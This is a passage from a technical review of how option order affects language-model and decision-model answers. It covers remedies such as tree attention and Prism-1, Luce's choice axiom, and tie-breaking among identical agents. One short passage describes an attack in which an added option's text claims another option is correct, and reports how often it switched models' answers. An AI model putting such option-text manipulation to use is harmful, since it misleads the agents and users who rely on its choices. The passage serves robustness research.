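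The models' overall accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%. The answer changed with the order on only a few percent of questions, but that share was much higher than the error rate. Suppose a model makes 24 errors on 100 questions, each asked in 24 orders, for an error rate of 1%. If all 24 errors are on one question, the model gets that question wrong in every order, and no answer changes. If they are spread over 24 questions, the answers to 24% of the questions change. An inconsistency rate well above the error rate therefore means that the model gets many questions right in some orders and wrong in others. A benchmark that used one order for each question would miss most of these failures.

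Order also matters for *few-shot prompting*, where the prompt includes worked examples before the question. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reordering the examples affected accuracy almost as much as replacing them. For each task, they chose ten sets of examples and tried ten orders of each. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 1.97 percentage points between orders of the same examples and 2.25 points between different sets in the same order.

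In classification, choosing different examples had 9% more effect than reordering them, but in tasks where the model writes out a solution, it had 46% more. Most of the models were open, with up to 27 billion parameters. For GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another, so a developer can't find a good order once and reuse it everywhere.

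Accuracy can also hide order dependence. If a new order corrects 20 answers and makes 20 others wrong, accuracy stays the same although 40 answers have changed. A changed answer may still be correct, because many different programs can solve the same programming task, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct answer. When Paruchuri and colleagues reordered worked examples for Gemini models, at most 0.5% of answers to school mathematics problems changed, compared with 32% to 54% on a programming benchmark.

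### Does reasoning first reduce the effect?

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might reduce order dependence because the reasoning comes after the whole list and can use every item in it. For example, a model could copy out the limits of two tools and compare them directly. But the causal mask prevents the reasoning from changing the representations of the tool descriptions, so the reasoning still starts from information that depends on the order. And when two tools are identical, comparing them gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

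Paruchuri and colleagues varied how many tokens Gemini 3.1 Pro could use for reasoning. On difficult medical questions with reordered evidence, the flip rate fell from 41% with about 1,000 tokens to 28% with about 24,000. On easier multiple-choice questions with reordered options, it stayed at 10% or 11% whatever the limit. The experiment used at most 100 questions per setting. It also didn't measure how the baseline changed, so some of the improvement may come from more consistent answers in general rather than less dependence on order.

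Prompting the two Gemini models to put the evidence into a standard form as they reasoned didn't help. Their flip rates rose by 2.7 and 1.3 points, and their accuracy fell slightly. The six commercial models in the audit had average flip rates of 13% to 31% even though they were already using a moderate amount of reasoning.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces order dependence is less direct for tools. The seven models tested by Blankenstein and colleagues all wrote a short chain of reasoning before each call and still had large positional biases, but the researchers didn't test them without it. In Wang's exploratory experiment, the first of two neutral tools had a 73-point advantage with o4-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Li and colleagues included two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Reordering the examples changed their accuracy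 by 3.6 and 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 and 1.2 points for ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The models differ in other ways too, so these results don't prove that reasoning increases order dependence, but they give no sign that reasoning reduces it.

A model may also write reasoning that justifies whichever answer the order favors. Paruchuri and colleagues used a language model to classify 126 cases in which a tested model changed its answer after the options or evidence were reordered. The classifier attributed 58% of these changes to the tested model constructing different arguments from the same content. This is weak evidence, because the classifier saw only short extracts from the answers, and three classifiers agreed only moderately better than chance. If the classification is right, someone reading the reasoning for a single order could find a plausible argument and no sign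 that another order would have changed the answer.

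## Can a language model be made to treat its options as a set?

A *decision model* is a language model that receives a context and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one forward pass, without written reasoning. Developers use decision models for quick choices inside larger systems, such as routing a document or picking an agent's next tool. Most of these models process the options as one sequence, so their answers depend on the order of the options for the same reasons as other language models' answers do. But a decision model only has to score options, so its designer can change how it processes the list without worrying about the quality of generated text. Several designs now make the answer independent of the order, and one also limits how adding an option can change the answer.

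### Accuracy in the worst order

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested ten decision models: eight open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two online services, TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. It measured *worst-case accuracy*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every order tested. A question that a model gets right in three orders out of four adds 0.75 to the average score but nothing to the worst-case score.

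A question with 151 options has far too many orders to test, so Liu and colleagues tested each question in only as many orders as it had options. The orders formed a *Latin square*, meaning that every option appeared exactly once in every position. For four options, one Latin square is ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. A model may still make an error on an untested order, so its true worst-case accuracy can be lower than the estimate but not higher. When the researchers tested two of the models they studied on all 24 orders of 300 four-option questions, worst-case accuracy was 5.3 and 4.3 points lower than the Latin-square estimates.

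On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the ten models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. The losses grew with the number of options. On CLINC150, where the model must identify what a user of a virtual assistant wants, the Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with four options and 55.8% with all 151. With 151 options, its average accuracy was 85.6%, but it answered only 37.8% of the questions correctly in every order.

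Part of this increase comes from Liu and colleagues' method, which tested questions with more options in more orders. A model that makes an error in 1% of orders, independently each time, will be right in all of 4 orders 96% of the time, but in all of 151 orders only 22% of the time. The Decisions API gave different answers to two orders of the same 151-option question only 13.5% of the time. Online services can also change their answers without any reordering. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Jev changed 1.3% of its answers when they repeated exactly the same question.

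Order dependence does grow with the number of options, though, even when the number of orders tested stays the same. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled each question's options once. On a set of banking requests, this changed 4.7% of the open model Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were 20.

Small differences also accumulate when an agent makes a series of choices. Liu and colleagues examined 190 web-browsing tasks with at least five steps each. For the most robust model, Mammoth 27B, the worst-case success rate fell from 88.8% of the average at the first step to 53.8% by the fifth.

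### Eight remedies on the same model

Liu and colleagues trained a baseline decision model from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 891,000 examples. They compared eight remedies, either by applying them to this baseline or by training new versions in the same way. The table gives averages over seven datasets and three training runs. The worst-case loss is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, and the time is the median for one question with 151 options.

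| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss, in points | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 | 41 ms |
| Calibration by average preference for each position | 67.9% | 12.5 | as baseline |
| Calibration with a temperature for each position | 68.0% | 10.4 | as baseline |
| Augmentation with new orders, two passes through the data | 68.6% | 9.8 | as baseline |
| Ensemble of eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 268 ms |
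| Ensemble of all K rotations | 60.5% on three datasets (baseline 59.5%) | 5.0 on three datasets (baseline 12.4) | 4,785 ms |
| Shortlist, then an ensemble of its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 ms |
| Separate encoding of each option | 60.5% | 0 | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 ms |

*Calibration* adjusts the model's probabilities after the forward pass, with the same correction for every question. But if a model favors the first option on half the questions and the last option on the other half, it favors the two positions equally on average, so calibration would not favor either, even though order affects every answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the baseline's order dependence varies from question to question.

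After four passes through the training data, the worst-case loss was 9.5 points with new option orders in each pass and 14.2 with the same orders in all four. Augmentation with new orders therefore helped, but training repeatedly on the same questions seems to have made the model overfit, which cancelled most of the gain.

An *ensemble* runs the model on several orders of the options and combines the answers. With two, four and eight random orders, the loss fell from 10.4 points to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5. An ensemble can instead use the rotations of the list, which put every option in every position but mostly keep the same neighbors together. For example, the rotations of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and B comes directly after A in three of the four. Starting from ACBD gives four different orders, so the combined answer can still depend on the original order.

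*Runoff*, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, removes this dependence by choosing the starting order itself. It works in two steps:

1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question about each option alone, and turn the answers into probabilities. Keep the smallest group of leading options that has at least 99% of the probability and at least three members.
2. Rank the shortlisted options by their probabilities, run the model on every rotation of that ranking, and average the results.

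The original order doesn't affect either step, so reordering the options can't change the answer if the model always gives the same output for the same input. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the options, none of the answers from Runoff changed with Qwen3-8B or Gemma 4 12B. With Jev, 0.9% changed because the service can return different probabilities for identical requests. The shortlist left out the correct answer on about 10% of questions with Qwen3-8B.

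*Separate encoding* processes the question and each option in separate runs, then compares the resulting representations. This lowered average accuracy by 7.4 points because the model has to summarise each option without access to the question. Liu and colleagues found the largest gap on questions with a negation. On 205 negated questions, separate encoding was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the baseline and 68.1% for tree attention. For example, when asked which option is not an electromagnetic wave, the model picked X-rays instead of sound.

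### Tree attention, token by token

*Tree attention* lets each option, such as "send email" or "send text message", attend to the question but not to the other options. A final *read-out token* combines the information the model needs to score them.

| Token | Ordinary position | Position with tree attention | Tokens it can use with tree attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "send" (email) | 101 | 101 | the context and itself |
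| "email" | 102 | 102 | the context and the email option so far |
| "send" (text message) | 103 | 101 | the context and itself |
| "text" | 104 | 102 | the context and the text-message option so far |
| "message" | 105 | 103 | the context and the text-message option so far |
| Read-out | 106 | 104 | the context, both options and itself |

With ordinary attention, swapping the options would change their positions and which option can use the other. With tree attention, the swap leaves the last two columns of the table unchanged. In both orders, each token starts with the same content and position and uses the same other tokens, so its representation after the first layer is also the same. The same argument applies to every later layer.

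The read-out token uses a weighted sum over the tokens of both options, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Its position comes after the longest option, so reordering the options doesn't change its position either. The model scores each option by comparing the read-out token's final representation with that of the option's last token. In the earlier proof's terms, reordering whole options by P now turns the mask M into PMPᵀ, as equivariance requires. Word order within each option still matters, because P moves each option as a block.

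*Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) shows, using a very similar design, that both changes are necessary. In a model based on Gemma 3 1B with ordinary attention, reordering the options changed 8.30% of answers. The new mask alone reduced this to 3.82%, while the new positions alone increased it to 12.16%. Using both reduced it to 0.11%.

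Two other models, based on Qwen3, still changed 0.7% and 1.2% of their answers with both modifications. An exactly symmetric design should change none, apart from rounding. In Liu and colleagues' own 1.7-billion-parameter model, rounding made the answer differ between at most 0.06% of pairs of orders on any dataset, and with more precise arithmetic it never differed. The 0.06% and 1.2% figures count slightly different things, but 1.2% is high enough that a tester should check whether some other part of the code depends on order. Amit trained each model only once.

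Tree attention is older than decision models. McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Set-Based Prompting in 2024. According to Teng and colleagues, it gives the items in a set the same starting position and blocks attention between them, without retraining the model. Set-LLM, which Egressy and Stühmer introduced in 2025, adds fine-tuning and lets prompt tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

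These changes can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that wasn't trained for them. When Teng and colleagues applied Set-Based Prompting to Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B without retraining, accuracy was only 48.1% and 50.9% on their benchmarks. But accuracy fell by only 1.1 points when Liu and colleagues added tree attention to their baseline without retraining. One likely reason is that their baseline had already learned to score each option at its last token.

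Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied similar masks and positions to models that accept images. This also reduced accuracy, so they trained the modified models to reproduce the original models' probabilities. This training outperformed fine-tuning on the correct answers by 1.95 to 4.20 percentage points.

A model whose answers are guaranteed not to depend on the order of the options can still be less accurate than one without that guarantee. Liu and colleagues' larger tree-attention model, which has 4 billion parameters, was right 74.3% of the time in every order. The slightly larger d3-mini was right 78.9% of the time on average, though its worst-case accuracy was 72.7%. Someone who lists the options in a random order would therefore get more correct answers from d3-mini. But the two models had different training data,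 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry on accuracy.

### What happens when someone adds an option?

An order-invariant model could still switch from one of the original options to another when a new option is added, even if the new one is obviously wrong.

Ordinary models are affected by options they don't choose. Huang and colleagues took questions with 20 options and shuffled the 17 that Qwen3-8B had scored lowest individually, keeping the top three in place. This changed 15.3% of the answers, almost as many as the 17.8% that changed when they shuffled all 20.

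Teng and colleagues therefore require a second property, *Luce's choice axiom*, which they take from a 1959 book by R. Duncan Luce. Write R(a | S) for the probability of option a when the available options are S. The axiom holds if

R(a | S) / R(b | S)

is the same for every set S that contains both a and b.

For example, suppose an agent has to contact a customer, and the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to email and 0.25 to a text message. A developer then adds a fax tool, and the model assigns it 0.2. Email was three times as probable as a text message, and the axiom requires that ratio to stay the same, so email should get 0.6 and a text message 0.2. A model that is only order-invariant could return 0.3 for email, 0.5 for a text message and 0.2 for fax, in every order. Adding the fax tool would then make the agent send a text message instead of an email. Under the axiom, a new option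 can become the top choice, but it can't change which of the old options is more probable.

Together, the two properties determine the form of the model's answer. Assume that every option always has a positive probability. Teng and colleagues, building on a theorem of Luce's, prove that a model is order-invariant and satisfies the axiom exactly when

R(a | S) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b in S. The score s(a) can depend on the context and on option a, but not on the other options or their order. In other words, the answer is a softmax over scores that each depend on one option alone.

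One direction of the proof assumes that the answer has this form. Reordering the options then only reorders the terms of the sum, so each option's probability stays the same. The ratio of the probabilities of options a and b is exp(s(a) − s(b)), which doesn't involve any other option.

For the other direction, suppose a model has both properties. Order invariance means that its probabilities depend only on the set of options. Choose any option r as a reference, let v(r) = 1, and for every other option a let

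v(a) = R(a | {a, r}) / R(r | {a, r}).

This is the ratio of a's probability to r's when they are the only two options. Now take any set S that contains a and b. By the axiom, their ratio in S is the same as in {a, b, r}. In that set of three, a is v(a) times as probable as r, and b is v(b) times as probable as r, again by the axiom. The ratio of a to b is therefore v(a)/v(b). This holds for every pair in S, so the probabilities in S are proportional to v. They must also add up to one, which gives

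R(a | S) = v(a) / Σ v(b).

Setting s(a) = log v(a) gives the softmax.

In the example, let the text message be the reference. Email is three times as probable as a text message, so v is 3 for email and 1 for the text message. If the model gives a fax and a text message equal probability when they are the only options, v is also 1 for the fax. With all three options, the probabilities must then be 3/5 for email and 1/5 each for the text message and the fax.

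This makes the model's behavior much easier to describe than order invariance alone does. A developer with 20 tools could offer the model 1,048,575 different nonempty sets. If the model is only order-invariant, a tester has to test each set separately, but if the axiom also holds, 20 scores determine the probabilities for every set. The scores can still be wrong, and they change with the context, so a tester has to measure them again for each new request.

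### Prism-1

Tree attention as Liu and colleagues implemented it has no such guarantee. The read-out token uses every option, and its representation affects every option's score, so adding an option can change the ratio between two others. *Prism-1*, the model that Teng and colleagues built, uses the same kind of mask and positions but has no read-out token. The shared context asks whether the following candidate is the correct answer, and the model scores each option at the option's own last token:

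s(a) = log P(yes) − log P(no).

Suppose the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.6 and 0.2 after the email option. That option's score is then log 3. If "yes" and "no" are equally probable after each of the other two options, those options both score 0. The softmax of the three scores again gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the developer later adds a fourth tool, the model has to process only that tool, because the other three scores stay the same.

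Teng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B on 9,100 questions and tested them on five benchmarks with 2 to 20 options per question. For comparison, they trained ordinary versions on the same questions, with the options lettered and in random order. The table's last column shows the share of questions on which at least one of ten irrelevant options, added one at a time, changed the answer from one original option to another. Each cell gives Gemma's result first, then Qwen's.

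| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by one shuffle | Questions where an added option changed the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list, trained on random orders | 80.4% / 77.9% | 7.1% / 7.4% | 11.7% / 11.6% |
| Average over rotations | 81.0% / 77.9% | 2.3% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Options in alphabetical order | 81.1% / 78.7% | 0 / 0 | 7.6% / 6.2% |
| Set-Based Prompting, no training | 48.1% / 50.9% | 0 / 0 | 34.1% / 28.6% |
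| Set-LLM | 75.5% / 72.1% | 0 / 0 | 11.2% / 15.7% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5% / 78.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The differences in accuracy between Prism-1 and the ordinary versions were not statistically significant. When the researchers counted only questions answered correctly both before and after a shuffle, the ordinary versions fell to 77.8% and 74.3%, while Prism-1 stayed at 79.5% and 78.0%.

Even when the options are sorted, the answer still depends on the sorting rule. Sorting them from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% and 8.5% of the answers.

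In the ordinary versions, an added option affected the answer mostly by shifting the positions of the other options. An irrelevant option placed last, where it shifted none of them, changed the choice on only 2–3% of questions. Such shifts can't explain the results for Set-LLM, which ignores the order of the options. Its answers changed because the tokens that determine the answer use every option.

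An attacker could add an option whose text claims that another option is correct. In the worst case tested, this switched Set-LLM's answer to the named option on 22.7% of questions with Gemma and 15.3% with Qwen. The rates for the ordinary versions of Gemma and Qwen were 23.1% and 9.6%. The attack never switched Prism-1's answer to the named option, because in Prism-1 no option's text can affect another option's score.

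However, text that an attacker puts in the shared context can affect every score. An option's text can also raise its score, for instance if it contains the kind of praise that made GPT-5.4-nano call the wrong tool in Wang's experiments.

### Near-duplicate options

Luce's axiom isn't always desirable. Teng and colleagues cite an objection that Gérard Debreu raised in 1960, now known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route. If the colour doesn't matter, we would expect the traveller to still choose the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. But the axiom requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely. Since the blue bus is just as attractive as the red one, each option gets a third, and the probability of choosing the car falls from a half to a third.

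Lists of tools often contain near-duplicates, such as the interchangeable weather services that Blankenstein and colleagues used. Suppose email has a probability of 0.75 and a text message 0.25, and a developer adds a second, identical email tool. Each email tool then gets 3/7, or about 0.43, and the text message gets 1/7. The original options keep their ranking, but an agent that acts only when the top probability is above 0.7 will no longer act. Teng and colleagues suggest merging duplicates before the model scores them. Letting a copy take probability mainly from the original tool instead would sacrifice the guarantee that an added option can't change the choice between the others.

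### Questions that require comparing options

Scoring each option on its own also makes it impossible to answer some questions correctly, such as which item is the odd one out. For apple, pear and hammer, the answer is hammer, so hammer must score higher than apple. For hammer, saw and apple, the answer is apple, so apple must score higher than hammer. Since the context is the same both times, each item's score is the same, and no set of scores can give both answers.

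"None of the above" is less of a problem. It has the same score whatever the other options are, so it can act as a threshold. For example, suppose v is 0.1 for a wrong answer, 10 for a right answer and 1 for "none of the above". The model then picks the right answer if it is there and "none of the above" if it isn't. But this works only if every right answer scores above the threshold and every wrong one below it, whereas in an ordinary question the right answer only has to score highest.

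Tree attention with a read-out token might still be able to pick the odd one out, because the read-out token can use all the items together. For example, the token could represent what most of the items have in common, and the model could then favor the item that fits that description least. A designer therefore has to choose between allowing such comparisons and guaranteeing that an added option won't change the choice between the others.

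Teng and colleagues found that letting a model compare its options helped only a little. They gave Prism-1 an extra layer that could compare the options, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points with Gemma and 0.7 with Qwen. But adding an irrelevant option still didn't change the model's choices, so they attribute the gain to better individual scores. Other ways of letting the options exchange information didn't improve accuracy by more than the normal variation between training runs. Comparisons could still help on other tasks, since the model can judge most options in these benchmarks on their own.

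Scoring options individually seems to require training. When Huang and colleagues used only Runoff's yes-or-no scores, without fine-tuning the models, average accuracy was 63.3%, compared with about 68% for an ordinary list and 69.0% for the complete method. Without fine-tuning, Prism-1 answered about 30% of validation questions correctly. Even after fine-tuning, it was 3.6 and 4.1 points less accurate than the ordinary versions on the one benchmark that had no training questions. That benchmark has only 139 questions, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of six comparisons.

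The models in these controlled experiments are also small. Liu and colleagues compared the eight remedies using one training recipe on a single model with 1.7 billion parameters, while Teng and colleagues used two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows whether the same constraints would reduce a much larger model's accuracy, or whether they would work for a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing.

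Even an exact guarantee covers only the scores for one decision. If a search tool selects which 20 tools to offer, its choice may depend on the order of the full catalogue. If two identical tools get equal scores, code that returns the first option with the highest probability makes the choice depend on their order again. Teng and colleagues' shuffle test would not reveal this, because they left exact ties out of the count.

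## Can identical agents coordinate when nothing tells them apart?

When a decision model gives two identical tools equal scores, the user can accept either one. But identical agents sometimes have to behave differently. If two identical delivery robots have two parcels to collect and both drive to the same one, the other is left behind. An equivariant model can't send the robots to different parcels if their inputs are identical, so something else has to make them act differently.

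### Why a tie stays a tie

Suppose the input x has one row for each agent, and a reordering P moves agent i into agent j's place. If the two agents' rows are identical, swapping them gives the same input, so Px = x. For an equivariant model f,

f(x) = f(Px) = P f(x).

P therefore leaves the output unchanged too, so agents i and j receive the same output. Because the proof holds for all weights, more training can't make their outputs differ.

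*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) generalizes this result by showing that the output of an equivariant function has at least as much symmetry as its input. The reordering doesn't have to be a swap. If six identical vehicles are connected in a hexagon, swapping two neighbors changes the connections, but moving every vehicle one place around the ring doesn't. All six therefore receive the same output.

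Real robots are rarely in exactly the same state, but near-ties also cause difficulties. Suppose two robots have speeds of 4.00 and 4.01 and are otherwise identical. Swapping them moves the input by about 0.014. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two robots' outputs can differ by at most 0.014L. A later step could still tell them apart, for instance by giving priority to the faster robot. But if each robot measures the speeds itself, a small sensor error could make each conclude that it has priority.

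If the model draws its outputs at random, two tied agents have the same probability of each action, but their individual draws can differ.

### The assignment game

Suppose two identical robots have to collect two parcels, A and B. Each robot chooses a parcel without knowing the other's choice, and they succeed if they choose different ones. A *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. If both robots observe the same thing and follow the same deterministic policy, they always choose the same parcel and fail.

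If each robot instead chooses A with probability p, independently of the other, they succeed with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is at most 1/2. With n agents and n tasks, there are n! successful assignments. If the policy chooses task k with probability pₖ, each of these assignments has probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This product is largest when every pₖ is 1/n, so the best possible chance of success is

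n!/nⁿ.

If identical agents each pick a task at random, and there are as many tasks as agents, the chance that they all pick different tasks is 22% for three agents, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. Numbered agents succeed every time if they all number the tasks in the same way, because agent 1 can take task 1, agent 2 can take task 2, and so on.

Researchers call the two-agent version the XOR game. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that agents can't solve it by learning a single shared policy, but can if each learns a separate one. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the loss from sharing a policy grows exponentially with the number of agents.

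A central controller that assigns both robots at once doesn't have this problem. It can choose (A, B) or (B, A) with probability 1/2 each, which treats the robots identically and always succeeds. Two identical robots that choose independently can't reproduce these probabilities, because each of these two assignments has a probability of at most 1/4.

### Electing a leader

Computer scientists have studied the same obstacle in *leader election*, where a network of computers has to choose exactly one of its members as leader. The network is *anonymous* if all the computers start in the same state and run the same program. According to *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021), Dana Angluin began the study of what anonymous networks can't do. Her 1980 work showed that certain symmetries make deterministic leader election impossible.

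*Pushing Boundaries* (2024), a review of leader election, gives the idea behind the proof. Suppose six anonymous computers form a ring and work in step. In the first round, they all send and receive the same messages, so they all move to the same new state. The same happens in every later round, so if one computer ever declares itself the leader, the other five do so at the same moment.

Leader election and the assignment game are equally hard on a ring. A leader can take the first task and pass a message around the ring that numbers the other computers. Conversely, if the computers can divide up the tasks, whichever one takes the first task can be the leader.

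A few different labels aren't always enough. Suppose the computers around the ring have the labels A, B, C, A, B, C. Each A has a B on one side and a C on the other, as it would in a ring of three labelled A, B, C. Two computers with the same label therefore behave identically forever. Mathematicians say the ring of six *covers* the ring of three, and Angluin's proof uses this relationship.

Identical computers in a ring can choose a leader if they use randomness. In the best-known method, by Itai and Rodeh, the computers in effect draw random numbers and send them around the ring. If one computer alone has the highest number, it becomes the leader. If several tie for the highest, they draw again. Each computer needs the size of the ring to detect when its own message has gone all the way around.

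*Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007) reports that if the computers in a ring know only an upper bound on its size, and that bound may be more than twice the true size, no classical algorithm can be free of error. Suppose the ring could have six or twelve members. In a ring of twelve, the second half might draw the same numbers as the first. Each computer would then receive exactly the messages it would receive in a ring of six, and the network would elect two leaders. This is unlikely, so an algorithm with a small probability of error is still possible.

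### Ways to break the tie

For five identical robots with five tasks, independent random choices succeed only 3.8% of the time, and deterministic communication never succeeds. Combining randomness with communication works much better. Each robot draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the robots take tasks in order from the highest number to the lowest. This fails only if two robots draw the same number. With 8-bit numbers, all five are different 96% of the time. With 32-bit numbers, a tie occurs about once in 430 million attempts. The robots have to draw their numbers separately, because a single random number that they all receive would leave them identical.

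*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds this method into a neural network. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 that all the agents can see. An attention mask stops each agent from using information about agents with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number chooses using only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest number can take all the others into account. The agents still share one set of weights.

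In the assignment game, this design succeeded every time with two agents and with three. The baselines with shared policies succeeded about 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three, the best that independent random choices can achieve. However, when Patil and colleagues trained the new design on two agents with three tasks, it failed to generalise to three agents with three tasks, although the network accepts teams of any size.

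Designers can also give each agent a permanent identifier. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this *agent indication* and traces its use with shared neural-network policies to work from 2016 and 2017. Every agent still has the same weights, but its input now includes its own identifier. This works without randomness or messages, but someone has to assign each agent a different identifier.

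The agents could also act in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. Patil and colleagues point out that this takes one round per agent and requires an order set in advance. If the agents have to agree on that order themselves, they face the original problem again.

Retries need less preparation. Suppose every robot picks a task at random, any robot that is alone at its task keeps it, and the rest choose again among the remaining tasks. Five robots then need about 3.5 rounds on average, compared with 26 if they all start again after every failure. The robots have to notice collisions and know which tasks are free. Even then, no number of rounds guarantees that they will finish.

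*Relaxed equivariance* means combining a symmetric network with a part that doesn't have to respect the symmetry. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues, 2025) does this for swarms of quadrotors, because most real machines don't have exact geometric symmetries. But every quadrotor runs the same combined policy, so two in identical situations would still act identically. To break a tie between agents, a designer would have to relax the permutation symmetry itself, for example by adding a different learned number to each agent's row. The outcome would then depend on the order in which the agents are listed.

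*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes two ways to understand a tie. Either the input lacks information the task needs, in which case the designer should add it, or several outputs are equally valid. In the second case, a model can remain equivariant by returning the whole set of valid outputs, as *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* explains. For the two robots, the set is {(A, B), (B, A)}, which stays the same when the robots swap. A central controller can then pick either member, but robots that act separately still have to agree on one.

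| Remedy | Result for five agents and five tasks | Symmetry between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random choices | 3.8% success | same probabilities for every agent |
| Broadcast random numbers (32-bit) | fails about once in 430 million attempts | same probabilities for every agent |
| Identifiers | always succeeds | lost, unless the identifiers move with the agents |
| Acting in turn | always succeeds, in five rounds | depends on where the order comes from |
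| Retries | about 3.5 rounds on average, with no fixed limit | same probabilities for every agent |
| Relaxed equivariance | depends on training | approximate at best |

### What breaking the tie costs a tester

Identifiers can eliminate the whole reduction in test cases that symmetry provides. Ten vehicles of four kinds have 1,048,576 ordered lists but only 286 orbits. If each vehicle's row also includes a unique number from 1 to 10, reordering the rows still makes no difference, so we can sort them by number. But the vehicle with each number can be any of the four kinds, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 orbits. The model is still exactly equivariant, but the tester must check as many cases as for an ordinary model.

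Random rankings have the same effect if the tester wants to check every possible ranking. A tester who only wants to estimate how often the system fails can sample rankings at random instead. To check the symmetry itself, the tester has to move each agent's random number with the agent, as in the DIFUSCO test.

A designer can avoid most of this extra testing by sorting the vehicles by kind, using identifiers only to order vehicles of the same kind, and giving the model each vehicle's place in the sorted list instead of its identifier. If two buses swap identifiers, they swap places in the list, but the model receives the same collection of rows, so the 286 cases are enough again. As with any sorting, though, the output can jump when two vehicles change places.

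Relaxed equivariance is the hardest to test because the model can respond to row order in ways nobody specified, so the tester can't rely on the orbits at all.

### How multi-agent learning uses the symmetry

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward that measures how well the policy does. When several agents learn together, their symmetry often helps more than it hinders, because most tasks contain something that distinguishes the agents. For example, in Cooperative Navigation, a common benchmark, a team has to cover a set of landmarks. This resembles the assignment game, except that the agents are normally in different places, so each can go to a landmark near it.

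*E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2024) lists three common ways to use the symmetry: a shared policy, an invariant critic, and a mean-field approximation.

A *shared policy* lets every agent learn from the experience of all the others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared shared and separate policies in battles from the video game StarCraft. Sharing gave a higher median win rate on all ten maps. The gain was tiny on the easiest maps, such as from 99.1% to 100%, but on two harder maps sharing raised the win rate from 11.4% to 88.3% and from 13.0% to 90.6%. These results are five years old and come from one learning method, but they explain why developers usually share policies despite the tie-breaking problem.

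A *critic* is a network that estimates how much reward a team can expect, and it guides the policy's training. If the agents are interchangeable, the estimate shouldn't depend on the order in which they are listed. Li and colleagues prove that the value for one agent depends only on its own state and on how the others are distributed among the possible states. Their critic therefore has the Deep Sets form, with an average over the other agents.

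They also prove that some optimal joint policy is permutation invariant. This is consistent with the assignment game, where identical agents succeed at most half the time, because a joint policy can coordinate the agents' choices, as the central controller does when it picks (A, B) or (B, A). Li and colleagues then restrict their agents to choosing separately, which rules out that kind of coordination. The theorem is a good reason to make the critic invariant, but it doesn't guarantee that agents acting separately can do as well as the best joint policy.

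A *mean-field approximation* replaces the other agents with their distribution, as if there were infinitely many of them. Ties between agents matter less when only the proportions making each choice count. If 1,000 agents each toss a coin to choose between two tasks, the number choosing the first task is between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. That may be good enough if the tasks need roughly equal numbers of workers, but tossing coins this way would be useless for giving 1,000 agents 1,000 different tasks.

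van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks*, combine permutations with rotations. Suppose four junctions form a square, and one agent controls the traffic lights at each. Rotating the whole map clockwise by 90 degrees moves the traffic at the lower-left junction to the upper-left one, and turns north–south traffic into east–west traffic. The upper-left agent should now do what the lower-left agent did before, but with the directions rotated. The design gets this behavior from message passing with constrained weights, so each agent needs only its own observations and messages from its neighbors. In van der Pol and colleagues' experiments, it learned from less data than networks without the symmetry.

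In this example, a symmetric policy can give tied agents different actions because their actions only have to match after a 90-degree rotation. If the traffic looks the same after that rotation, and the lower-left light is green for north–south traffic, the upper-left light has to be green for east–west traffic.

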